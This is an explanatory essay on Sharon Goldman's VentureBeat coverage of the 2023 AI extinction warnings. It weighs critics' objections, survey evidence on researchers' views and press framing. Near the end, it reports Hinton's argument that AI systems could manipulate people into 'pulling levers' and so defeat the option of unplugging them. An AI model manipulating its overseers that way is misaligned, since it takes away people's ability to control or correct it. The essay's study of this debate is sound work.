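# Sharon Goldman's Reporting on the 2023 AI Extinction Warnings

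## Who is Sharon Goldman, and what were the 2023 warnings?

Sharon Goldman is a journalist who has covered artificial intelligence since April 2022, first at the technology news site VentureBeat, then at Fortune from spring 2024, and since June 2026 in her own newsletter, Ground Level AI. She was previously a freelance business writer, and Talking Biz News listed CIO.com, Adweek and Modern Jeweler among her earlier outlets. In *A new day, a new dawn, a new role*, Goldman recalled that she panicked at first when she took on the AI beat, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and that she hoped to offer "balanced and nuanced reporting" on an overheated field. At Fortune she co-wrote the newsletter Eye on AI and kept covering people she knew from her earlier reporting. *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that Dan Hendrycks, whose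 organisation had issued one of the 2023 warnings, had added a data-labelling company to his advisory roles. Bospar's podcast interview *AI Journalism From the Ground Up With Sharon Goldman* (2026) marked the launch of Ground Level AI.

In 2023, midway through Goldman's time at VentureBeat, two public statements about the dangers of AI set off a dispute among the people who build and study it over which dangers deserve attention. Some researchers gave priority to existential risk (x-risk), the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable, irreversible catastrophe. They mostly feared artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Other researchers wanted to put present harms first, meaning the damage AI systems already do through bias, misinformation, faulty automated decisions and aid to cyberattacks. Many of the best-known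 critics were AI ethics researchers, who study the social harms of systems in use. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell are the most often named. People who thought AI might well destroy humanity were liable to be called "doomers", a usually unfriendly term that VentureBeat mostly kept in quotation marks.

### The pause letter

The earlier of the two statements is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March 2023. The institute is a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from powerful technologies, and its founders include the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Most of the public heard of the letter a week later. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, counted more than 1,100 signatories on the morning of 29 March, and Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins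 hundreds of signatories in open letter* dates the signature of Bengio, Mila's founder, to the same day.

Somebody shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended, and people added the names of others who had not signed, either as a prank or with worse intent. The Future of Life Institute (2023) admitted this two days later and tightened its checks. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

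The signatories wanted all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and it had to include all the key actors. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". Work on existing systems and AI research in general could continue. Kahn pointed out that the proposal did not define how to measure a model's power or explain how anyone would verify that a lab had stopped.

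The letter gives its reasons as four questions. Should people let machines flood information channels with propaganda and untruth? Should they automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones? Should they develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outsmart and replace them? Should they risk losing control of civilization? The letter argues that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders" and that labs should build powerful systems only once there is good reason to be confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. It also cites OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and responds, "That point is now."

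The later quarrel tended to blur the differences between those four questions. The first two concern propaganda and lost jobs, ordinary social harms that people can worry about without believing in superintelligence. The word "extinction" does not appear in the body of the letter, and AGI comes up only once, in a reference to the OpenAI document. The first footnote, which lists research on AI's risks, includes both Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the 2021 paper in which Bender, Gebru and two co-authors criticised the rush to ever larger language models. Bender quickly objected to the letter anyway. The last two questions, however, are plainly about existential risk, and the institute behind them exists largely to reduce it, so readers had reason to take the letter for an x-risk document.

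VentureBeat's report on the letter needs a small correction because it quotes a passage that does not appear in the text the institute archived in May 2023. The passage is about how quickly AI systems gain capabilities with more data and compute, and it ends with the idea that no single company can forecast the consequences for society. It may come from material the institute circulated alongside the letter, but a reader of the article would think the signatories had signed it.

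"Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for labs and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, enforced by outside auditors, so that any system meeting them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers would work with policymakers on new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, liability for harm that AI causes, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. Legislation on this scale would normally take several years. The letter cited human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous) and eugenics as precedents for halting a technology.

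Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, headed the list of prominent signatories, followed by Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Elon Musk also signed, as did the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI was building generative models. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI researcher, signed because he liked the overall spirit, though he told his Twitter followers that he still thought language models were shallow and nowhere near AGI. The institute conceded that not all its signatories agreed with it completely, and Marcus shows how far they could disagree. The prominent names include three DeepMind researchers but no head of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic.

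### Hinton's departure and the Statement on AI Risk

On 1 May 2023, news broke that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google after a decade at the company. Hinton had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and with Yann LeCun of Meta. VentureBeat later wrote that he left to speak freely about the risks of AI. MIT Sloan reported his view that Google had done nothing wrong and that competition between companies and countries made the technology inevitable. Fortune (2023) reported that Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, was upset that he had not spoken out while he held power there. His exit mattered to the warnings because a famous scientist who was not among the pause letter's listed names was now free to sign the next one.

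The next warning came on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories hold that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other society-wide dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center is a San Francisco nonprofit led by Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher. It got most of its money in 2023 from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good.

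A short preamble explains the statement's purpose. Experts, journalists and policymakers were already discussing "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI", but people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones. The Center wanted to remove that obstacle and create common knowledge of how many people took the severe risks seriously. The preamble does not dismiss present harms.

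The signatories deliberately kept the statement to 22 words because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Hendrycks said that a long menu of interventions "dilutes the message". The short statement drew people who would never have signed a demand to halt their own training runs, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day of release.

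DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that Hinton and Bengio were at the top of the list of signatories. The list also includes Bill Gates, the congressman Ted Lieu, the climate writer Bill McKibben, a former UN disarmament chief and several professors at Chinese universities. Bengio, Russell and Mostaque had also signed the pause letter.

The sentence could attract such wide agreement because it committed nobody to anything. It contains no deadline, no policy and no account of how extinction might happen. A lab head could sign it and approve a larger training run the same day without contradicting it. On the day of release, Goudarzi (2023) asked why the makers of a technology they fear so gravely go on improving it. Some critics answered that the motive was regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that should restrain them to their own advantage. But an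 empty commitment is not evidence of a false belief, and many of the academics who signed had no AI company to protect.

### What followed

No lab paused. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concludes that the letter made headlines but had no effect on the industry's pace. Musk, for example, signed the call for a pause in March, but VentureBeat reported that by July he had a new AI company, xAI, with AGI as its goal and Hendrycks as an adviser.

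The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with a statement against superintelligence, meaning AI that could outthink people at nearly every cognitive task. More than 1,000 early signatories called for a ban on developing such systems, with no six-month limit this time, until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak, Richard Branson, former US national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Russell said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

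### The VentureBeat articles

Eight VentureBeat articles from March 2023 to January 2024 follow the dispute. Goldman is the most likely author of all eight because she was the site's senior AI reporter throughout, and several of the texts point to a single writer. An editorial insertion in the Cho interview identifies the interviewer as the author of the 31 May report, in which Sara Hooker called x-risk a fringe topic. The January 2024 column opens with its writer recalling the December column. This evidence is weaker than a byline, and Goldman's farewell note names none of the eight articles, so VentureBeat is the safer name to credit. Some of the dates also come from clues in the articles. Best of AI's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* (2023), an aggregator's summary, is an outside record of the December column.

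- Late March 2023: VentureBeat interviewed Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and former White House adviser, about Senator Chris Murphy's claim on Twitter that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry. Murphy himself was the subject and not the interviewee.
- The following day: VentureBeat reported on the pause letter and the objections to it.
- 31 May 2023: VentureBeat gathered criticism of the Statement on AI Risk, which had come out the day before, from researchers including Hooker, who headed the nonprofit lab Cohere for AI.
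- Early June 2023: VentureBeat interviewed Kyunghyun Cho, a New York University professor known for foundational work on machine translation. The trade press picked the interview up, among others in Techzine's *Prominent researcher downplays AI fears*.
- July 2023: VentureBeat covered Hendrycks's appointment at xAI and set out how four leading labs stood on AGI, x-risk and effective altruism.
- Late October 2023: VentureBeat followed a public argument over x-risk among four pioneers of the field, Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Andrew Ng.
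- 19 December 2023: VentureBeat ran a first-person column whose author regretted having missed the effective altruism connections behind an earlier story on AI security.
- January 2024: VentureBeat published the sequel, in which the same columnist asked AI executives and policy experts outside the movement what they made of its influence in Washington.

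## What objections did her articles report, and do they hold up?

The first objection was to a tweet by Senator Chris Murphy. On 26 March 2023 he wrote that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry although nobody had programmed it to. The tweet, which Gizmodo (2023) reprinted, ended with "Something is coming. We aren't ready." Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute replied that every sentence was incorrect, and Gebru asked the senator not to spread misinformation. In *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, Mitchell (2023) regretted not having been more polite. She had also slightly overstated her case. ChatGPT did not decide to learn chemistry, but nobody wrote the chemistry into it by hand either, since the model learned it from the text OpenAI trained it on.

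VentureBeat asked Suresh Venkatasubramanian about the dispute, and he thought Murphy was sincere but mistaken about where the danger was. He said the tax authorities were auditing Black taxpayers at three times the rate of white ones, and "that is not a sentient AI problem" but a fault in an automated decision system. He also said people would get hurt if somebody put a chatbot on a suicide hotline, so any system used there needed strict rules, whether or not it was ChatGPT. He called ChatGPT's three "thinking" dots and word-by-word typing deceptive because they make users feel that a person is at the other end.

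He went further and called the fear of sentient AI "disinformation", an organised campaign to get one message to people at the highest levels of power. He did not know who was behind it, and he allowed that it might just be a "collective mass freakout". His evidence was a travelling presentation on deepfakes and a few newspaper op-eds. That is very weak evidence of a conspiracy, since people who share a fear will tend to write op-eds about it in the same month. The tax example is much better, but it only establishes that present harms are real, which hardly anyone who signed the warnings would deny. It counts against the warnings only if talk about future AI keeps people from fixing the audits.

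### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Three of the researchers in VentureBeat's 31 May report argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from present problems. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, complained that the press often reports existential threats as fact, and that repetition normalises the belief that only dangers to civilisation as a whole matter. Sara Hooker thought it good that some people work on long-term risks, but said too many were doing so given how poorly anyone can estimate them. Meanwhile, researchers were struggling with false outputs, models that serve only part of the world, and a lack of computing power for audits. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, pointed to Gebru's tweet comparing x-risk talk to a DDoS attack, in which an attacker floods a server with junk traffic until real users cannot get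 through.

Riedl conceded that people can worry about two things at once, and that the people behind the Statement on AI Risk had said so. He said that worry "is in infinite supply" but research funding and attention are not, and that the people who talk loudest about extinction already have plenty of both.

There are two claims here, one about what people worry about and one about where money and official attention go, and only the first has been properly tested. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, each with a lead text, about AI as a catastrophic risk. A second group read about present harms, a third about benefits,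 and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged how capable AI was of causing each, how likely each was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

As expected, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They also raised ratings of its capability to cause present harms, by 0.18 points in the first study and a statistically weak 0.12 in the third. If the distraction argument were right, ratings for present harms should have fallen. In the third study, participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

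One result weakly supports the critics. In the second study, readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale than the control group did. After correction for the number of hypotheses, the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The larger third study repeated the measurement and found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, too small to distinguish from zero.

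This is good evidence against the simple version of the argument, but some readers have overstated it. The LessWrong essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". But five headlines in one sitting are far fewer than the flood in Gebru's comparison. More importantly, Hoes and Gilardi asked members of the public what concerned them. They did not look at research grants, committee hearings or regulators' time, which Riedl and Hooker mostly had in mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a literature review, makes the same distinction. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms out of view. Hoes described the finding modestly, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks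 does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

The funding version of Riedl's argument depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. If a donor who pays for x-risk research would never have paid for research on biased software, the bias researchers have lost nothing. But a legislative committee that spends an afternoon on a superintelligence hearing cannot spend that afternoon on tax audits. Riedl's argument is therefore more plausible for official attention than for philanthropy, but nobody in the VentureBeat articles offered figures for either.

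### How worried are AI researchers?

Hooker also told VentureBeat that x-risk had been a "fringe topic" at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, in early May 2023. The few people who talked about it there said they felt marginalised. Other critics in the article claimed more broadly that most AI researchers were not highly concerned about x-risk.

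Five months later, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at ICLR and five other leading venues. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, received 2,778 responses, 15% of the researchers they reached. They asked respondents to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among possible long-run outcomes. The median respondent gave 5% to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%. Asked directly about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording.

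This worry does not look fringe, but the same respondents were, if anything, more troubled by ordinary harms. When asked about eleven scenarios, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of worsening economic inequality. Most (68%) also thought good outcomes from such machines were more likely than bad ones.

Later surveys seem to contradict this one because they asked different questions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) got usable responses from 4,260 researchers and asked them to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only about 3% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use at 11%, followed by misuse at 10% and misinformation at 9%.

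The median probability that researchers give for extinction measures how likely they think it is, while the share who name it as their top worry measures how it ranks among their concerns. Suppose a hundred researchers each think AI has a 5% chance of wiping out humanity but worry more about misinformation. The median is 5%, and the share is zero. If instead three researchers are nearly certain of doom and the other ninety-seven think it impossible, the median is zero and the share is 3%. A critic would therefore be wrong to cite the 3% as evidence that researchers dismiss extinction, as would a campaigner who cited the 5% as evidence that they are preoccupied with it.

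The 3% also looks less like a dismissal when compared with the shares for other worries. No single worry got more than 11%, and bias, the standard example of a present harm, got 4.5%. Another 4% wrote about alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will do what people want and stay under human direction, which is at least closely related to existential risk. O'Donovan's team presents the result as a corrective to the "AI safety" focus on speculative dangers, but it would work nearly as well as a corrective to a focus on bias. The paper came out in March 2026, but the team collected its data in June and July 2024, and only about 4% of the people invited ended up in the final dataset.

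Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning pioneer who had also criticised the Statement in VentureBeat, refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey because many questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines surpassing people at every task would be built, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the survey never specified how extinction would happen. Grace replied that at least one survey ought to ask researchers whether they think existential risk is a concern. A more serious problem with the 5% figure appears in her own paper, which cites an experiment where college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending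 on how researchers asked the question. The survey is decent evidence that many researchers would not call the risk negligible, but it doesn't reliably show how large the risk is.

A smaller study, Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), surveyed 111 AI experts and found the same mixture of views. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, and 42% thought AGI was too far away to worry about. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with basic AI safety concepts. Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better, but worried people may simply read more about AI safety.

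The newest evidence fits Hooker's description less well. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if things went on as usual. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. The five risks they rated most severe included both dangerous capabilities and false information, so the experts did not divide into the two camps of 2023.

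In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems.

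Hooker was probably right about what people discussed at ICLR in 2023, and right that most researchers worked on other problems. But the surveys do not support the stronger reading that researchers had considered the risk and dismissed it.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

VentureBeat reported that Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, suspected the pause letter would "benefit the companies that it is supposed to regulate, and not society". Two months later, Jernite explained how that might happen. Some of the people warning of extinction also wanted governments to license AI developers. If a technology might end the world, letting only a few responsible companies build it sounds reasonable, and those companies can then say that they should help write the rules. He added that OpenAI had meanwhile threatened to leave the EU if it found the rules there too strict.

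Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made the fullest version of this case in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the day the Statement appeared. They argued that the greatest risks of a technology usually come from people who use it to gather power and wealth. The industry leaders who signed were best placed to do that, they said, and the rules those leaders proposed would "further cement their power". They also argued that if current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies should shut down their data centres at once, but if that danger depends on a further scientific breakthrough, harms already under way are more urgent.

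The dilemma is a bit too quick. A danger ten years off can be urgent today if the precautions take ten years, which is how most people think about climate change. As for the motive, profit does not explain why so many academics signed. The argument also fits the pause letter worse than it fits the Statement, because a halt to training anything beyond GPT-4 would have hurt the leading labs most. (It might have helped those trying to catch up, Musk among them.)

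Some direct evidence about motives comes from Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then at MIT, who questioned 37 expert signatories of the pause letter and summarised the results in Communications of the ACM. Many did not expect or advocate a pause, and many were not mainly concerned about existential risk. They signed because they thought companies were releasing barely tested systems that nobody understood. Some hoped the letter would give cautious developers an excuse to slow down, or push regulators to move faster. Their worries, which were much like Narayanan's, included misinformation, lost jobs, people's attachment to chatbots and the power of large technology companies. These answers make it hard to see the people questioned as a front for industry, but 37 volunteers cannot represent tens of thousands of signatories, and the study does not cover the Statement, which the lab heads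 signed.

Capture does not require bad faith, since a sincere professor can support a licensing scheme that happens to protect OpenAI. Companies' behavior is a better test, and there the record is mixed. If fear of extinction were good for business, one would expect the whole industry to spread it, but Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in June 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI showing up. When California legislators wrote a binding safety bill in 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. That counts against the idea that the companies wanted strict rules, though it is consistent with Jernite's suspicion that they wanted rules of their own making. In at least one case, government intervention restricted a leading lab: the Forecasting Research Institute noted that in June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models.

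Narayanan and Jernite identified a real hazard in one kind of policy, licensing, but that hazard is not a reason to think the warnings are false. Critics of licensing could have interests too, since a company like Jernite's employer would gain little from rules that restricted open models.

### Is "too powerful AI" the wrong thing to fear?

Emily Bender made a more fundamental objection to the pause letter. She thought its signatories had misidentified the source of the harm. She wrote on Twitter that the risks "have never been about 'too powerful AI'", but about power concentrated in human hands, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and the natural one. The Stochastic Parrots paper's listed authors made the same point in a joint reply. They argued that harms come from the acts of people and corporations that deploy automated systems, so regulation should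 force those companies to be transparent and accountable.

This is persuasive as a description of the harms of 2023, such as decisions about whom to audit, which no superintelligence made. The letter also refers to "nonhuman minds" where it could have referred to companies, though it does say that such decisions should not be left to unelected tech leaders. But "never" claims too much. Dietterich, another critic in VentureBeat's coverage, thought the greatest risk from computers was cyberattack, and observed that programs become more powerful tools for designing attacks as people encode more knowledge in them. That harm needs a human attacker, but it gets worse as the system gets better. Lazar and colleagues likewise expected a "rogue human" with AI's help to be a danger long before a rogue AI. If they are right, the power of the system matters a great deal, even to someone who does not fear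 machines with plans of their own.

Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution thought the letter's hypotheticals had little to do with how large models work, and wanted independent outsiders to be able to access and audit the models. The letter also calls for outside auditors, so the two sides were closer on this point than their tone suggested.

Joanna Bryson, of the Hertie School in Berlin, had a more practical complaint. She said the letter did not acknowledge that Europe was well advanced in writing its AI Act. She asked why the signatories, if they wanted a moratorium, were not working through UNESCO or the Internet Governance Forum. She argued that the world needed safe products, which meant documented good practice, regulation and audits. Bryson was right about the omission, which was strange for a letter that calls for new regulators. But some of the Act's enforcement powers over the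 most capable models took effect only in August 2026, almost three years after a six-month pause would have ended. She also called the letter "more BS libertarianism", which is hard to reconcile with its call for governments to impose a moratorium.

Gary Marcus agreed with a fair amount of this but signed anyway, saying he "didn't let perfect be the enemy of the good". He argued that language models, though shallow, "can still do real damage", and that the letter would start a conversation people desperately needed. He described to the New York Times a "perfect storm" of corporate irresponsibility, widespread adoption, missing regulation and unknowns. None of these concerns depends on superintelligence. But a signature endorses the whole text, and the public could not see which parts he meant. His private reservations therefore don't address Bender's fear that the letter would teach people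 the wrong picture of AI.

### Public concern in late 2026

The conversation Marcus wanted has happened. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. A senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, then put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that a specialists' argument had suddenly reached lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people.

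That same month, about two-thirds of respondents in a US poll saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Landymore (2026) credits the poll to Politico in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, but that headline overstates the finding, because people can see a moderate risk without being terrified. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%.

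The public still worries about AI's present harms. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were concerned about AI taking jobs. Axios reported that the public had been souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject. Nobody can know how much more people would have cared about these issues without three years of extinction warnings, because there is no control group.

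## Whose voices did she carry, and how did she present them?

The pause letter report quotes six people, none of whom VentureBeat interviewed for it. The quotes from Narayanan, Bender and Bryson come from their tweets, Engler's from remarks to Tech Policy Press, and Marcus's from Twitter and the New York Times. Venkatasubramanian's come from a VentureBeat interview the day before, in which he was discussing Senator Murphy and some op-eds rather than the letter. Of the six, only Marcus had signed the letter. The report names Bengio, Musk and Wozniak only as signatories, though it does mention that the letter covers impersonation and disinformation as well as superintelligence.

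The 31 May report on the Statement took more reporting. VentureBeat interviewed four critics, Hooker, Riedl, Jernite and Dietterich, but none of the hundreds of people who had signed. It quotes a tweet by Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, and takes a quotation from Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, from Fast Company. Hinton, Altman and the long-time AI pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky are only mentioned by others. The article includes one tweet by Gebru, which Jernite pointed out to the reporter. Her small role is odd because Riedl, a professor, complains in the same article that extinction talk drowns out people from marginalised communities who know AI's harms at first or second hand, and readers mostly hear about those people from him.

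The choice is defensible. The signatories had a website, a list of famous names and front-page coverage. The critics had nothing comparable, and some did not want it. Jernite found a counter-letter "tempting" but preferred to get on with his work. Fewer people would have known these researchers disagreed if a reporter had not called them. The article's first sentence also makes clear that it is about pushback.

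Still, readers learned what critics thought of the signatories' reasons but not what those reasons were. Riedl tried to be fair, distinguishing people who think AI has already crossed a dangerous threshold from those who expect it to soon, those who are waiting to see, and those who think AGI needs another breakthrough. He also allowed "room for concern", though he had seen no evidence of existential risk that he found highly credible. But even a fair-minded critic is no substitute for a signatory, because he can only report the arguments that didn't convince him.

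The wording also favours the critics. One early sentence begins "The truth is, most AI researchers are not focused on" x-risk and ends with "they emphasize", so it presents a contested claim as fact before attributing it to the critics. The article also uses "explain" three times for what critics say, which implies that they are right. These choices are minor and common in articles written on deadline, but here they all favour the same side.

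### How Axios and the Associated Press covered the same dispute

Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* covered the pause letter at about the same time and sorted the participants into more camps. It described longtermists like Musk, who fear that a future AI could destroy humanity; critics like Bender, who think the letter exaggerates what language models can do; and a pro-innovation camp that wanted no pause. Daniel Castro of the industry-funded Information Technology and Innovation Foundation worried that China would gain an advantage. Ng thought only governments could enforce a moratorium and that doing so would be terrible policy. Arati Prabhakar, the White House science director, doubted there was "a single plug" to pull.

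VentureBeat's report includes almost nothing from this third camp, so its readers could easily have thought that everyone who opposed the pause wanted to talk about bias instead. But it did let Marcus defend his signature, while Axios did not interview a signatory. Axios explained the signatories' case in its own words, and rather crudely, as the fear of an AI with "the goal of destroying humanity". The usual argument requires only an AI that pursues some other goal and has no reason to spare people.

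The Associated Press did better on this point. *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) took Hinton's words from a conference talk, but Bengio spoke to the agency directly. He was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton but more optimistic, and he thought that just saying "We're doomed" would not help. His main concern was that people would exploit chatbots to destabilise democracies, spread disinformation and mount cyberattacks. The most prominent scientist to sign the pause letter was therefore worried first about misuse, which was also the critics' concern. The agency learned this from one phone call, and neither of VentureBeat's reports on the two statements contains anything like it.

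O'Brien also quoted the critics. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, called the fearmongering "detached from the reality" of what models could do. Gomez had co-written the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. The article mentions that Hinton had invested in Cohere. Margaret Mitchell was most upset that Hinton stayed silent at Google even after the company ousted Gebru in 2020. Google then forced out Mitchell too. She called it "a privilege" that he could skip over discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography to worry about something further off.

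Whittaker's criticism was similar but harsher. VentureBeat quoted her phrase about Hinton's "autumn-years redemption tour", which sounds like a personal dig out of context. She explained her reasoning in the full interview, Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. Whittaker had organised Google staff against a Pentagon contract for drone vision software, and she never saw Hinton at a rally or heard of him supporting the organisers when the company turned on them. She argued that warnings work only if the people giving them are safe, so a senior scientist who stays silent while colleagues lose their jobs is "tacitly endorsing" their punishment. (Google maintains that she chose to leave.) She was also responding to Hinton's remark on CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Hinton did not answer Fast Company's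 request for comment.

Hinton may still be right about AI, even if he was late to warn about it. But we can learn something here about whose warnings get a hearing, and Whittaker pointed out that the earliest concrete ones had mostly come from women, particularly women of colour. Her case against the danger is weaker. She saw no evidence that large models are conscious, and she noted that people can still unplug the servers. But Hinton's argument does not depend on consciousness. He told the conference that systems which had read everything Machiavelli wrote would learn to manipulate people, and that even without any direct control "they can certainly get us to pull levers". On that argument, the people who could unplug the servers would be among those manipulated. It is fair to question whether a machine could really do this, but VentureBeat's report did not include Hinton's argument, so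 nobody in it had the chance to raise that question.

### Kyunghyun Cho and the "hero scientist"

Goldman gave Kyunghyun Cho more space than any other critic in a June 2023 VentureBeat interview, and his position was harder to categorize than the introduction suggests. He accepted that a rogue AI "can be dangerous", as can nuclear weapons and climate change, but objected that the recent Senate hearings had produced no proposals about anything besides rogue AI. He had read the whole transcript and noticed that when Senator Lindsey Graham raised the military use of AI, which was already happening, Altman had no suggestion for regulating it. Cho also noted that nobody had discussed how AI might make healthcare fairer.

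To forecast how much a danger matters, a person has to choose a probability for each possible future and a value for how good or bad it would be, multiply the two, and add up the results. Cho said there is "always subjectivity" in both choices. Two researchers could agree on every fact about GPT-4, and agree that extinction would be a thousand times worse than the harm biased software is certain to do, but give extinction different probabilities. If one chooses 5% and the other 0.01%, the expected loss from extinction is fifty times the loss from biased software for the first researcher and a tenth of it for the second. They will disagree about nearly every policy, and no experiment available today can settle who is right.

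This is a good reason not to treat Hinton's number as a measurement, but it applies equally to estimates near zero. Cho mostly kept to his own rule and would not tell people how risky he thought AI was, because "My authority is not well-calibrated". But he also said it was "incorrect" that AI would kill everyone, and agreed with Hooker that the worried were a fringe group in machine learning. Later surveys make that description doubtful. Subjective probabilities also need not be arbitrary, since people can give reasons for them and change them when the evidence changes.

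Cho then turned to Hinton and Bengio. He respected both and had worked with them, and Bengio was once his supervisor, but he thought the press had made them into "hero scientists". He said nobody had ever gone into a lab alone and come out twenty years later with AGI, because progress in machine learning had always been the work of thousands of people. He had once thought the hero story was harmless fun, but had come to think it gave two individuals' opinions far too much weight. He thought there was a reason why "they always put Geoff and Yoshua at the top" of these letters.

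Cho's "always" is wrong, since Hinton was not among the pause letter's listed names, though he and Bengio do come first and second on the Statement. Cho was probably also wrong about why the Statement had so many names. The Center for AI Safety meant it to create common knowledge of the concern, so that everybody would know about it and know that the others knew. A researcher who is privately worried but thinks nobody else is will probably keep quiet. Such a person needs to see a long list of names, not just two heroes. But an alphabetical list would have served this purpose just as well, and the center chose to start with two Turing Award winners, so Cho was right about the order.

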